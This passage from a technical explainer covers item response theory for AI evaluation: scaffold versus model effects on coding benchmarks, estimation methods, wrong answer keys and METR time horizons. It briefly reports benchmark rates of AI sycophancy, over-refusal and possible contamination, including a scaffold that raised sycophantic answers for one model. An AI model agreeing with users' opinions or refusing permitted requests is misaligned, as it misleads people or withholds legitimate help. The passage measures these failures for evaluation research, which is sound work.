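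In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put more weight on the exceptions. On the SWE-bench leaderboards as of July 2026, they found that results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied by 29.8 percentage points across nine scaffolds, while the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified spanned only 8.8 points. They also compared pairs of scaffolds that had each run the same two language models. In six of nine cases, the gap between the scaffolds changed significantly from one model to the other, after a correction for multiple tests.

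Some of these interactions may come from the choice of scale. The software company EPAM's agent beats SWE-agent, another scaffold, by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 51 with Claude Sonnet 4. A scaffold effect that is constant in logits could also produce a smaller gap with Claude Sonnet 4 if both scaffolds solve most of the tasks with that model.

A reversal is stronger evidence, because a change of scale cannot change which scaffold scores higher. EPAM's agent does better than the Agentless scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but worse with GPT-4o, and the advantage shifts by 15.1 percentage points between the two models. A comparison with a third scaffold, AutoCodeRover, also reverses.

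However, both reversals involve EPAM's agent, whose results vary a lot. Three submissions labelled with the same scaffold and language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. Liu and colleagues used the average, 53%, which puts EPAM only a few points ahead of Agentless. If they had used only the weakest submission, Agentless would be ahead with both language models. They acknowledge that the significance tests ignore this variation, because the tests resample tasks but not runs.

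The reversals fit Bulut's variances, even though the pair share is only 5%. In the core, the general effects of two scaffolds differ with a variance of 2 × 0.85 = 1.70, and the pair terms add 2 × 0.31 = 0.62 for each language model. If these effects are normally distributed, the better scaffold for one language model would be the worse one for another about 24% of the time. The order of two language models would reverse between two scaffolds only about 11% of the time, and Bulut observed 2 reversals in 15 such comparisons. A company can therefore be fairly confident that a better language model will stay better in its own scaffold, but much less confident that a scaffold that did well with one language model will do well with another.

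These three studies share much of their data, since all of them use the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and Bulut took the Terminal-Bench results from Ge and colleagues. Experiments designed to run each model in each scaffold are more independent, but some are tiny. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three language models in four scaffolds on 15 retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by one task in three of the scaffolds and by three tasks in the fourth. With one attempt per task, that two-task change in the gap could easily be chance.

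*Harness-Bench* (2026) is much larger, covering every combination of ten language models, seven scaffolds and 274 tasks. On one measure of success, stronger language models varied less between scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between strength and variation. On the share of tasks completed with full credit, the correlation was only 0.16. Whether the scaffold matters less with a stronger language model therefore depends on how success is measured.

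A scaffold can also help on some tasks and hurt on others, so two scaffolds with the same average score can solve different tasks. None of the sums above allow for this. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) separated these task-specific effects from general ones and estimated an 84% probability that the task-specific effects vary more between scaffolds than between language models.

### Predicting a pair that nobody has run

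Bulut also measured how well the sum predicts a run's overall success rate from its language model and scaffold alone. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for runs whose language model and scaffold both appear elsewhere in the data.

| Prediction | SWE-bench Verified (36 runs) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (102 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model plus scaffold, in logits | 7.4 | 4.1 |
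| Average of the same language model's other runs | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Average rates added together | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Average of all runs | 19.3 | 18.4 |

The item response model clearly beats adding average rates, but so does ignoring the scaffold and averaging the language model's other runs. On SWE-bench Verified, this simple average does slightly better than the item response model. Knowing the scaffold adds little to these predictions, at least for the average success rate.

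The additive rule predicts a success rate by adding the language model's average to the scaffold's average and subtracting the average of all runs. This double-counts the language model's strength when strong models tend to run in the same scaffolds. Suppose a strong language model succeeds 70% of the time and a weak one 40%, and the scaffold makes no difference. Scaffold A has three runs with the strong model and one with the weak one, and scaffold B has the reverse. The averages are 62.5% for A, 47.5% for B and 55% overall. For the strong model in A, the rule predicts 70 + 62.5 − 55 = 77.5%, but the true rate is 70%.

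Condition factors calculated from the same averages lead to the same error, as they did for long inputs and missing tools. For the weak language model in B, the product rule predicts a failure rate of 0.45 × (0.60/0.45) × (0.525/0.45) = 70%, but the true rate is 60%.

Bulut did not test a product of factors, and neither did Ge and colleagues or Liu and colleagues. Bulut also did not compare the logit model with a sum of percentages in which both effects are estimated jointly. Liu and colleagues fitted such a sum to the average scores in their connected core, and it explained 98.9% of the variance. But with 10 scaffolds and 7 language models, the sum had 16 free parameters for only 20 averages, so the close fit is weak evidence. The large errors from adding average rates therefore show how much error confounded averages introduce, but not that logits are better than percentages or well-estimated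 condition factors.

The item response model's advantage also depends on having both the language model and the scaffold of a SWE-bench run in the training data. When only one of them was included, the item response model's error rose to 11.2 points, compared with 9.6 points for adding average rates.

A short test of the actual model and scaffold is more accurate than all of these predictions. Bulut simulated a test that uses task difficulties from the other runs and picks each new task to match the current estimate of the system's ability. After 25 tasks, its estimate of the success rate on all 500 was off by 3.2 points on average, compared with 7.0 points for the plain success rate on 25 random tasks. A company that can run its own system on tasks of known difficulty has little reason to predict its average success rate from the results of other people's combinations.

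### Why leaderboards give no causal effects

The connected core lets us separate the two effects arithmetically, but the resulting estimates aren't causal. Leaderboard teams choose which language model to run in which scaffold. A team may spend months adapting its prompts to one language model, or have early access to a new one. The estimated effect of its scaffold then includes the benefit of that work or access, and another company that installs the same scaffold may see none of it. Both Bulut and Liu et al. describe their estimates as observational for this reason.

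Teams also choose which runs to submit. If they submit only those with good scores, the missing runs bias the comparison, and no statistical adjustment of the published results can recover them.

Two runs labeled with the same language model and scaffold can still use different versions, prompts or numbers of attempts. When Bulut predicted a new run of a pair that was already in the training data, the 95% intervals contained the true ability only 58% of the time, so runs with the same labels differ by more than measurement error. The pair term combines these unlabeled differences with chance and real interaction between model and scaffold. Liu and colleagues found that only 61 of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified had a single usable label for the language model.

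Faulty result files can also create apparent interactions. Bulut removed two runs whose task-level results contradicted their reported scores, including one with every task marked unsolved but a reported score of 69.6%. Leaving them in would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67.

Estimating the causal effects of model and scaffold requires a crossed design, in which one team runs every model with every scaffold and repeats each combination to distinguish interaction from chance. *MedicalHarness* (2026) uses such a design for medical tasks and reports the variation between repeated runs separately from the interaction.

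### A crossed experiment on safety

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran a crossed experiment on safety benchmarks. Six language models from early 2026 each answered 2,617 test cases directly and in three scaffolds, which gave 60,112 usable answers after exclusions. ReAct lets the language model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the language model criticizes the first copy's answer, which the first copy can then revise. Map-reduce splits the question into smaller ones, answers them in separate calls, and combines the results.

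The benchmarks were BBQ for social bias, TruthfulQA for misconceptions, a set of questions on sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions), and a mix of XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether a system refuses the right requests. The table shows how much each scaffold changed the share of safe answers, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
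| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Gringras shows that ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold make almost no difference on average across the benchmarks, with both effects within a 2-point margin set in advance. But the multi-agent scaffold's small average effect combines a loss of 7.6 points on BBQ with gains on two other benchmarks.

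Under map-reduce, the failure rate across all four benchmarks rises from 24.1% to 31.4%, a condition factor of 1.3. The factor is 2.2 on TruthfulQA alone and about 0.7 on XSTest and OR-Bench. Switching to logits doesn't remove this variation, because the effect changes direction between benchmarks.

The scaffold's effect also changes direction between language models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and raised it from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. The average effect across language models was close to zero, so an analyst who used it would be wrong about both systems.

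Even in a controlled experiment, a scaffold can change several conditions at once. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, but map-reduce usually left the answer options out of the smaller questions it passed on. To test whether this explained the loss, Gringras added the options to every call on 200 cases from BBQ and TruthfulQA with five language models. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama 4. The new prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, so restoring them may not account for the whole recovery.

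The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how this could lead to double counting. It failed 11 of the 200 cases when it answered directly, 43 with map-reduce, and 14 with map-reduce and the options restored. The factor for map-reduce is 43/11 = 3.9, and the factor for missing options within map-reduce is 43/14 = 3.1. An analyst who listed both as separate conditions would predict a failure rate of 0.055 × 3.9 × 3.1 = 66%, three times the actual 21.5%, because the map-reduce factor already includes the effect of the missing options. If the analyst instead calculates the map-reduce factor with the options restored, it is 14/11 = 1.3, and the product matches the actual rate.

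The instructions inside a scaffold are another hidden condition. In a further experiment on BBQ, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only the instructions. With minimal instructions, accuracy stayed within 4 points of that for direct answers. With instructions to check aggressively for bias, it fell for all six language models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points. A factor for "adding a reviewer" would therefore depend heavily on the reviewer's prompt.

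Gringras also asked whether safety rankings would hold up with other scaffolds and benchmarks. The generalizability coefficient, G, estimates how much of the variation in language models' average scores reflects differences that would persist. A value of 1 means the ranking would carry over completely, and 0 means it would be uninformative. The estimate is 0.25, but with only five language models in this analysis, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.88. Dropping the sycophancy questions raises the estimate to 0.58.

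Benchmarks seem to be a bigger obstacle to general rankings than scaffolds. The interaction between language model and benchmark accounts for about 59% of the variance in the G analysis. In a separate breakdown of individual answers, the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variance and the scaffold 0.5%. These percentages include variation between individual answers, so they are not comparable with Bulut's, which cover only differences in ability.

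The experiment has some weaknesses. Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in the study, although map-reduce still lowers safety by 5.6 points when that model is excluded. The scaffolds are simple versions without web search or other external tools, so the causal effects apply to these implementations and not to every product with the same general design.

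## Estimating the parameters from few systems and many items

The examples so far have mostly treated abilities and difficulties as known. In practice, a program has to estimate both from the response matrix. Psychologists developed the usual methods for exams in which thousands of students answer a few dozen questions. AI benchmarks often have thousands of items and fewer than 200 systems, so the estimates for single items and conditions, which a risk analyst needs most, are often the least certain.

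### From answers to parameters

The program looks for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most probable. Let y be 1 if system i succeeds on item j and 0 if it fails, and let P be the model's success probability for that cell. The likelihood of the whole matrix is the product over all cells:

L = ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ Pᵢⱼ^yᵢⱼ × (1 − Pᵢⱼ)^(1 − yᵢⱼ)

Suppose a system passes an item of difficulty 0 and fails one of difficulty 2. Under the Rasch model, an ability of 1 gives this result a probability of 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53, and an ability of 3 gives it 0.95 × 0.27 = 0.26. An ability of 1 is therefore the better estimate.

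The difficulties are unknown too, so the simplest method, joint maximum likelihood, alternates between estimating abilities and difficulties. It starts with a guess at the difficulties, finds the best abilities for them, then finds the best difficulties for those abilities, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), an analysis of a large multiple-choice exam for language models, avoids this method because each added system brings another unknown ability, which leaves the item estimates biased however many systems there are. With AI data, the reverse problem is more serious, because each added item brings another unknown difficulty. With two systems and a Rasch model, the method estimates the gap between their abilities at twice its true size, even with a million items. The overestimate is about 9% with 12 systems and 1% with 100.

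Marginal maximum likelihood doesn't estimate the abilities one by one. It assumes that they follow a distribution φ, usually normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and averages the likelihood of each system's answers over that distribution:

L = ∏ᵢ ∫ [∏ⱼ Pⱼ(θ)^yᵢⱼ × (1 − Pⱼ(θ))^(1 − yᵢⱼ)] φ(θ) dθ

The program first finds the item parameters that maximize this product, then estimates each system's ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this method for their safety benchmarks.

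Bayesian sampling starts with a prior for every parameter, which is a distribution of plausible values before seeing the data. It then draws thousands of sets of values for all the parameters, favoring sets that fit both the data and the priors. The spread of the draws measures the uncertainty. According to *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference* (2021), the most accurate sampling methods are prohibitively slow on large data sets, while marginal maximum likelihood is faster but captures uncertainty poorly.

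Variational approximation replaces the sampling by fitting a simpler distribution, such as a separate normal distribution for each parameter, to the exact distribution of the parameters. It adjusts the centers and widths until the two are as close as possible. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) found it orders of magnitude faster than sampling and equally accurate. The intervals can be too narrow if the simpler distribution ignores correlations between parameters.

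### Few test takers, many of them related

A long benchmark measures abilities well. With 500 tasks per run, Bulut estimated the abilities of coding agents with a typical standard error of 0.14 logits. But adding items does not improve the estimate of any one item's difficulty, because that estimate depends on a single column of the response matrix. The table shows the best case, in which the abilities are known and every system has a true failure probability of 10% on the item.

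| Systems | Standard error of the difficulty | 95% interval for the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.61 logits | 3% to 27% |
| 170 | 0.26 logits | 6% to 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 logits | 8% to 12% |

Halving the error takes four times as many systems. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found the same rate of improvement in simulations. They also point out that running one system many times does not add test takers. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), for example, uses up to 32 attempts per item from each language model. The repeats reduce the chance variation in each model's score on an item, but they do not measure the item's difficulty for other systems.

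The systems are also not independent draws from a population. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* started with 1,000 leaderboard entries, which included 869 distinct models and only 50 combinations of base family and size. When the researchers split the entries into two random halves and fitted each separately, the two sets of difficulties had a correlation of 0.992. A random split puts close relatives in both halves, so the correlation shows that 500 entries are enough to measure difficulty for this mix of families, but it is little evidence about a system from a new family. Splitting the entries by family would be a harder test.

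The systems' abilities may not follow a normal distribution, which marginal maximum likelihood usually assumes. In *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from many agent benchmarks, the estimated abilities are skewed, with a long tail of weak systems.

### Testing the estimates on simulated data

Researchers can find out how much these problems matter by simulating data with known parameters and checking whether the software recovers them. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) did this under 18,000 conditions, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. They generated answers from three item response models and compared four estimation methods: marginal maximum likelihood, Bayesian sampling, variational approximation, and a neural network method like the one Zhou and colleagues used.

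None of the methods worked well in all conditions. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, and the more scalable methods could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few systems or when abilities were not normally distributed. This is a problem for AI evaluation, where a benchmark can easily have too many items for the classical methods and too few systems for the scalable ones.

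Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues consider 30 test takers too few to recover item parameters well and recommend that researchers simulate from their own fitted model. *Messier* fits groups of benchmarks with as few as 20 language models. It uses the one-parameter model, which needs less data than models with more parameters, but its difficulty estimates for single tasks still deserve caution.

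In a simulation of this kind, the researcher treats the fitted parameters as the truth, generates an artificial response matrix with the same systems, items and gaps as the real one, fits the model to this matrix, and compares the new estimates with the original parameters.

Bulut followed this advice with artificial leaderboards close to the real ones. Each had 15 language models, 6 scaffolds and 200 or 500 tasks, and included either 30% or 60% of the 90 possible model-scaffold pairs. The estimated difficulties had a correlation of 0.96 with the true ones. Because the true difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, this still leaves a typical error of about 0.42 logits, which can turn a failure probability of 5% into 3.3% or 7.4%.

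The simulation's 95% intervals were also too narrow for pairs of model and scaffold that were missing from the data. They contained the true ability only 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the condition. Bulut attributes this to the small number of scaffolds. Running more of the possible pairs improved the predictions, but adding tasks helped little.

Good parameter recovery is necessary, but it doesn't show that the model fits real systems. The artificial answers are generated from the fitted model, so the simulation can't show whether real systems have two abilities instead of one, or whether a condition affects some tasks more than others.

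### Priors and the split-half test

With few systems, some estimates become infinite. Suppose the five strongest of ten systems pass an item and the five weakest fail it. A steeper curve always fits these answers better, so the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Software usually stops at a limit. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026), which analyzes questions from the difficult expert test Humanity's Last Exam, reports discriminations from 0.00 to 5.00, the cap the researchers set. An estimate of 5.00 could therefore stand for any value of 5 or more.

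Difficulty estimates are unstable for items with almost no discrimination. Each difficulty is the ratio of two fitted numbers, and for these items the denominator is close to zero, so a small change in the data can change the estimate a lot. Takayama and Shimizu set the discrimination to zero for 121 of 270 high school mathematics questions. For such items, analysts should use the predicted success probabilities, which remain stable, rather than the difficulties.

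Fonseca Rivera and colleagues limited extreme estimates by using priors that make very large values unlikely. To test the effect, they randomly split the language models in half and fitted each half separately. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other.

| Benchmark | Retained without priors | Retained with priors |
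|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Some loss is inevitable, because selecting the highest estimates also selects for errors that inflated them. Each half also had fewer than 100 language models, so a fit to the full set should lose less. But even with priors, the items with the highest estimates lost a quarter to a third of their apparent discrimination, and overestimating discrimination makes strong systems look too safe. If an item has a fitted discrimination of 2 and a system's ability is two units above the item's difficulty, the model predicts a failure probability of 1.8%, but the probability is 6.2% if the true discrimination is 68% of the fitted value.

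Priors cannot replace comparisons that nobody ran, and adding more tasks helps little. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* calculates that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of language model rankings by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the benchmarks cover so few scaffolds.

### Using answer probabilities

If recruiting more systems is impossible, researchers can try to learn more from each answer. On a multiple-choice question, a language model assigns a probability to every option. A model that gives the correct option 51% and one that gives it 99% both score 1 if they choose the most probable option, although the second is much more secure. Takayama and Shimizu propose replacing the 1 or 0 with q, the probability of the correct option. Each cell then adds this to the logarithm of the likelihood:

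q × ln P + (1 − q) × ln(1 − P)

If q is 1 or 0, this is the ordinary formula, so one fit can combine systems whose probabilities are available with systems that have only answers available.

In simulations with 100 items, Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 systems that had only right-or-wrong scores. Adding 50 systems with probabilities reduced the error in the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong scores. When they instead started with 100 systems that had probabilities and added systems with right-or-wrong scores, the error at first increased, because their method gives noisy and precise observations the same weight. The gain from adding systems with probabilities depends on how much the probabilities vary around the model's predictions, and Takayama and Shimizu chose that amount for the simulation instead of measuring it.

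A more basic problem for a risk analysis is that the method assumes the average probability of the correct option equals the success rate. If a system assigns a 60% probability to the correct option and always picks the most probable option, it never fails that question, but the method treats it as failing 40% of the time.

This difference appears in Takayama and Shimizu's data for 22 language models on MMLU, where right-or-wrong scores tended to give higher abilities than answer probabilities did. When they took the most probable option as each model's answer, the average accuracy came much closer to that in the right-or-wrong records. Answer probabilities may therefore give better estimates of items' relative difficulty, but the analyst still needs real answers to find out how often a system fails. Many companies also don't release the probabilities, and a model that reasons before it answers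 has no single probability to record. Most agent tasks don't have answer options.

### Wrong answer keys and leaked answers

More systems or better methods will not help if the scores are wrong. When an item has the wrong answer key, capable systems are marked as failing it when they answer correctly, and the model usually estimates the item's difficulty as high.

Wrong answer keys create a false condition effect if they are more common under one condition. Suppose a system really fails 2% of tasks, whether the input is long or short. The answer key is wrong for 10% of the long tasks and 2% of the short ones, perhaps because annotators lose track in long documents, and every attempt on a task with a wrong key counts as a failure. The measured failure rates are then 11.8% and 4.0%, which gives a condition factor of about 3 even though input length has no effect.

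Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used answers from 114 language models to search for wrong answer keys in 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They fitted a four-parameter curve to each item twice, once with the upper asymptote fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. If the second curve fits better, stronger models agree with the key less often than weaker ones, which suggests the key is wrong.

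This test flagged 874 items. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong key, excluding items where either answer was acceptable. Of all flagged items, 81% had a key that was wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of unflagged items. GPT-5.4 made these judgments by weighing other models' arguments for and against each key, so they may share the panel's mistakes. GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, but removing it hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items.

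Labeling errors can make a condition look harder than it is, which may explain some of the extra difficulty of the hard version of RM-Bench, a test of whether a system can pick the better of two responses. Land and Bikel flagged 15% of the easy chat items, 13% of the normal ones and 32% of the hard ones. One cause they identify is a template that pairs a short response, labeled as better, with a detailed response that contains an error. The short response may leave out so much that the detailed one is still more useful.

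An expert should review flagged items before analysts delete them. The test also flagged six of the 165 questions it covered from GPQA Diamond, whose answer keys experts had checked. On some hard questions, weak models guess at random while strong ones give the same plausible wrong answer, and analysts cannot distinguish this from a wrong key by looking at the answers alone. Deleting such questions would remove the failures that a risk analyst most needs to know about.

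The audit needs a reasonably large panel of models too. Land and Bikel repeated it with fewer models and checked what share of the 100 most suspicious items had a wrong answer key. The share was 98% with all 114 models, 97% with 57, 90% with 29 and 71% with 7.

Contamination, where a system saw the test items during training, has the opposite effect on difficulty and makes the items look easier than similar new tasks. Wrong keys can help detect it, because a system is unlikely to match many of them on its own. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, a type of model that scores other models' responses, agreed with the detected wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. This is consistent with contamination, but the developer might instead have tuned the model to the benchmark's style. They could not tell which, because the training data are not public.

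### What a risk analyst should demand

An analyst who receives a table of difficulties and condition effects should ask for the item-level data, because no one can find a wrong answer key or refit a model from average scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that such data should be a standard part of publishing results. The paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 language models to over 160,000 items. OpenEval's format keeps the original item separate from the exact input the model received and has fields for the model's settings and tools, which an analyst needs to code conditions such as a long input or a missing tool. The number of models per data set ranges from 11 to 252, so some data sets have too few models to estimate item parameters.

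The data should include repeated attempts. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues retested the same language models, the typical model's scores changed on 2.8% of the items in one safety benchmark and 25% in TruthfulQA, where the automatic grader is sensitive to small changes in wording. One model's scores changed on 33.6% of the TruthfulQA items after two months, far more than chance would explain. A single old result may describe a different system from the one that now has the same name.

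The analyst should also ask for a recovery simulation with the same number of systems, the same conditions and the same missing combinations as the real data. Its most useful result is how often the intervals contain the true failure probability.

To check calibration, Land and Bikel hid a random 10% of the answers and predicted them from the rest. The average calibration error was 1.2 percentage points, and the log-loss was 0.271, compared with 0.339 for a method that used only each item's average score. The fit was worst on the parts of the benchmarks with the most suspected wrong keys. Hiding single answers is an easy test, because the model has still been fitted to other answers from the same system and other answers to the same item. If the analyst plans to predict failures on new tasks, the test should hold out whole tasks, or whole systems if the predictions are for a new system.

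Finally, the uncertainty in the failure probability has to include the uncertainty in every parameter. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* does this by recalculating its results for each draw from a Bayesian fit. Many reported intervals omit some of this uncertainty. Takayama and Shimizu, for example, note that some of their standard errors for abilities treat the item parameters as exact. Suppose a model predicts a failure probability of 1.8%, a logit of −4, for a task with a missing tool. The standard errors are 0.14 logits for the ability, 0.42 for the difficulty and 0.35 for the effect of the missing tool. The 95% interval is 1.4% to 2.4% if it includes only the uncertainty in the ability. It is 0.6% to 5.2% if it includes all three and their errors are assumed to be independent.

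## From fitted parameters to a failure probability

A fitted item response model gives the probability that one system fails one task under stated conditions. A risk analyst usually needs a broader estimate, such as how often the system will fail on a company's actual work or how likely two safeguards are to fail together. Calculating these requires averaging over tasks, and this step can reintroduce double counting that the analyst had avoided until then.

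### Averaging over the real task mix

The analyst first lists the tasks that the system will face and works out what share of them comes with each combination of conditions, x. For each combination, the analyst needs g(b | x), the distribution of difficulty among those tasks, where b is the difficulty a task would have with no bad condition present. The next step adds δ(x), the effect of the conditions in logits. The last step averages the failure probability over these difficulties and over h(θ), a distribution that describes the uncertainty about the system's ability:

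P(failure | x) = ∫ ∫ [1 / (1 + e^(−(b + δ(x) − θ)))] g(b | x) h(θ) db dθ

The overall failure rate is the average of these probabilities, weighted by the share of tasks with each combination of conditions.

As in the hidden-difficulty example, tasks that come with a bad condition may be harder even without it. That extra difficulty belongs in g(b | x), and δ(x) contains only the difficulty that the condition itself adds.

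Suppose a system with all its tools fails 2% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. A missing tool triples the odds of failure, which raises these rates to 5.8% and 56%. Each month, a company gives the system 700 tasks with all its tools, and 80% of these tasks are easy. It also gives the system 300 tasks with a tool missing, and only 20% of these are easy. The system fails 7.6% of the first group and 0.2 × 5.8% + 0.8 × 56% = 46% of the second, or 19% overall. The table shows how the 46% changes if the analyst takes the difficulties or the tool effect from the wrong source.

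| Calculation for the tasks with a missing tool | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Difficulties with all tools, plus the true tool effect | 46% |
| Difficulties from runs without the tool, plus the true tool effect | 67% |
| Difficulties with all tools, plus an effect from comparing the two groups | 69% |
| Difficulties of all 1,000 tasks, plus the true tool effect | 25% |

The 67% results from repeating the earlier mistake of adding the tool effect to difficulties estimated from runs without the tool. An analyst who has only those runs can get the correct 46% by using the difficulties unadjusted, but can't predict the effect of supplying the tool.

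The 69% comes from the less obvious mistake of counting task difficulty twice. Tasks with a missing tool fail 46% of the time and the rest fail 7.6% of the time, so their odds of failure differ by a factor of 10.4. The analyst attributes all of that gap to the missing tool, but most of it exists because those tasks are harder, which the difficulties already account for. Using the difficulties of all 1,000 tasks causes the opposite error, because tasks with a missing tool are harder than average.

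The analyst must also average the failure probabilities rather than the difficulties. If a system fails a typical task 10% of the time and the difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 logit, its average failure rate is about 13%, because the harder tasks raise the rate more than the easier ones lower it. Uncertainty about ability has the same effect on the average, but it affects all the tasks at once. If the system's ability is 1 logit lower than the estimate, its failure rates on the easy and hard tasks are 5.3% and 54% instead of 2% and 30%. The analyst should therefore report a range for the failure rate as well as the average.

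### Failures that share a difficulty

Risk analysts often combine probabilities in an event tree, a diagram that starts from one event and branches on whether each later step succeeds or fails. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. This is exact if each probability takes the earlier steps into account, but goes wrong if the analyst uses the same average failure rate at every branch.

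Take the earlier population of half easy tasks (2% failures) and half hard ones (30%), with an average failure rate of 16%. Suppose a company lets the system try a task again whenever the first attempt fails. If the two attempts were independent, both would fail 0.16 × 0.16 = 2.6% of the time. But both attempts are at the same task, so the correct figure is 0.5 × 0.02² + 0.5 × 0.30² = 4.5%. In general:

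P(both fail) = (average failure probability)² + variance of the failure probability across tasks

Here the variance is 0.14², or about 2 percentage points. After one failure, the chance that the task is hard rises from 50% to 94%, so the second branch of the event tree should have a failure probability of 28% instead of 16%. The relative gap widens with three attempts, where the probability that all fail is 1.4%, compared with 0.4% under independence.

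Ignoring shared difficulty slightly overstates the risk when a single failure is enough to cause harm, as in a chain of necessary steps. The probability that at least one of the two attempts fails is 27.5%, but assuming independence gives 29.4%. For backups, where harm requires every attempt to fail, ignoring shared difficulty understates the risk.

Using a different system as the backup helps less than it might seem, because AI systems tend to fail on the same tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit METR tested systems on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The average correlation between two systems' success rates across these tasks was about 0.73. Some of this correlation arises because the tasks range from one second to 30 hours of human work, so a company whose tasks are all of similar length would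 probably see a lower correlation.

Item response models handle shared difficulty well if the analyst multiplies the failure probabilities within each difficulty and then averages across difficulties. But repeated runs can agree even more than shared difficulty implies. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's later data on 228 tasks and 26 systems. When a system attempted the same task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. A model that predicts success from task length and treats attempts as independent would predict about 60%.

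Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which explains some of the agreement. Nguyen and Fithian also allow for a system that is unusually good or bad at a particular task by adding a correlation ρ between attempts at the same difficulty. If each attempt fails with probability p, both fail with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 10% and ρ = 0.2, chosen here for illustration, both fail 2.8% of the time, compared with 1% if the attempts were independent.

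METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the same pattern in GPT-5. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, two attempts at a random task in this range both fail about 42% of the time, compared with 25% if the attempts were independent. The rate is higher because retrying is of little use on the third that it always fails.

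### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's data are a useful test of the whole calculation because METR measures difficulty in a unit that anyone can interpret. For most tasks, it paid skilled people to do the task and took the geometric mean of their successful times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted this curve for each system:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, β is the slope, and h is the 50% time horizon, the human time at which the system has a 50% chance of success. The horizon does not measure how long the system itself works. The curve resembles the Rasch model, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, but each system has its own slope and the difficulty comes from human times instead of the response matrix.

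When the slope is 1, the odds of failure are t/h. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) gives METR's horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%, which implies a slope very close to 1. The odds of failure on a 15-minute task are therefore about 15/59, which is a failure probability of 20%.

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for o3, one of the best systems of early 2025, and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. METR then warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the estimates in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon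 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

A failure probability calculated from such a figure depends on human task times, which are rough, especially for long tasks. With a horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 1, a one-hour task would have a failure probability of 1/41, or 2.4%. In the version of the task set from January 2026, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and relied mostly on estimates for the rest. In a later analysis of its modeling choices, METR (2026) found that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time.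 If the one-hour task really takes four hours, its failure probability is 9%.

The kind of task matters even more. METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. If the same ratio held for a system with a 40-hour software horizon, the system would fail at least half of one-hour visual computer tasks. Human time predicts failure only within a type of work whose horizon someone has measured.

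### Tasks of the same length are not equally hard

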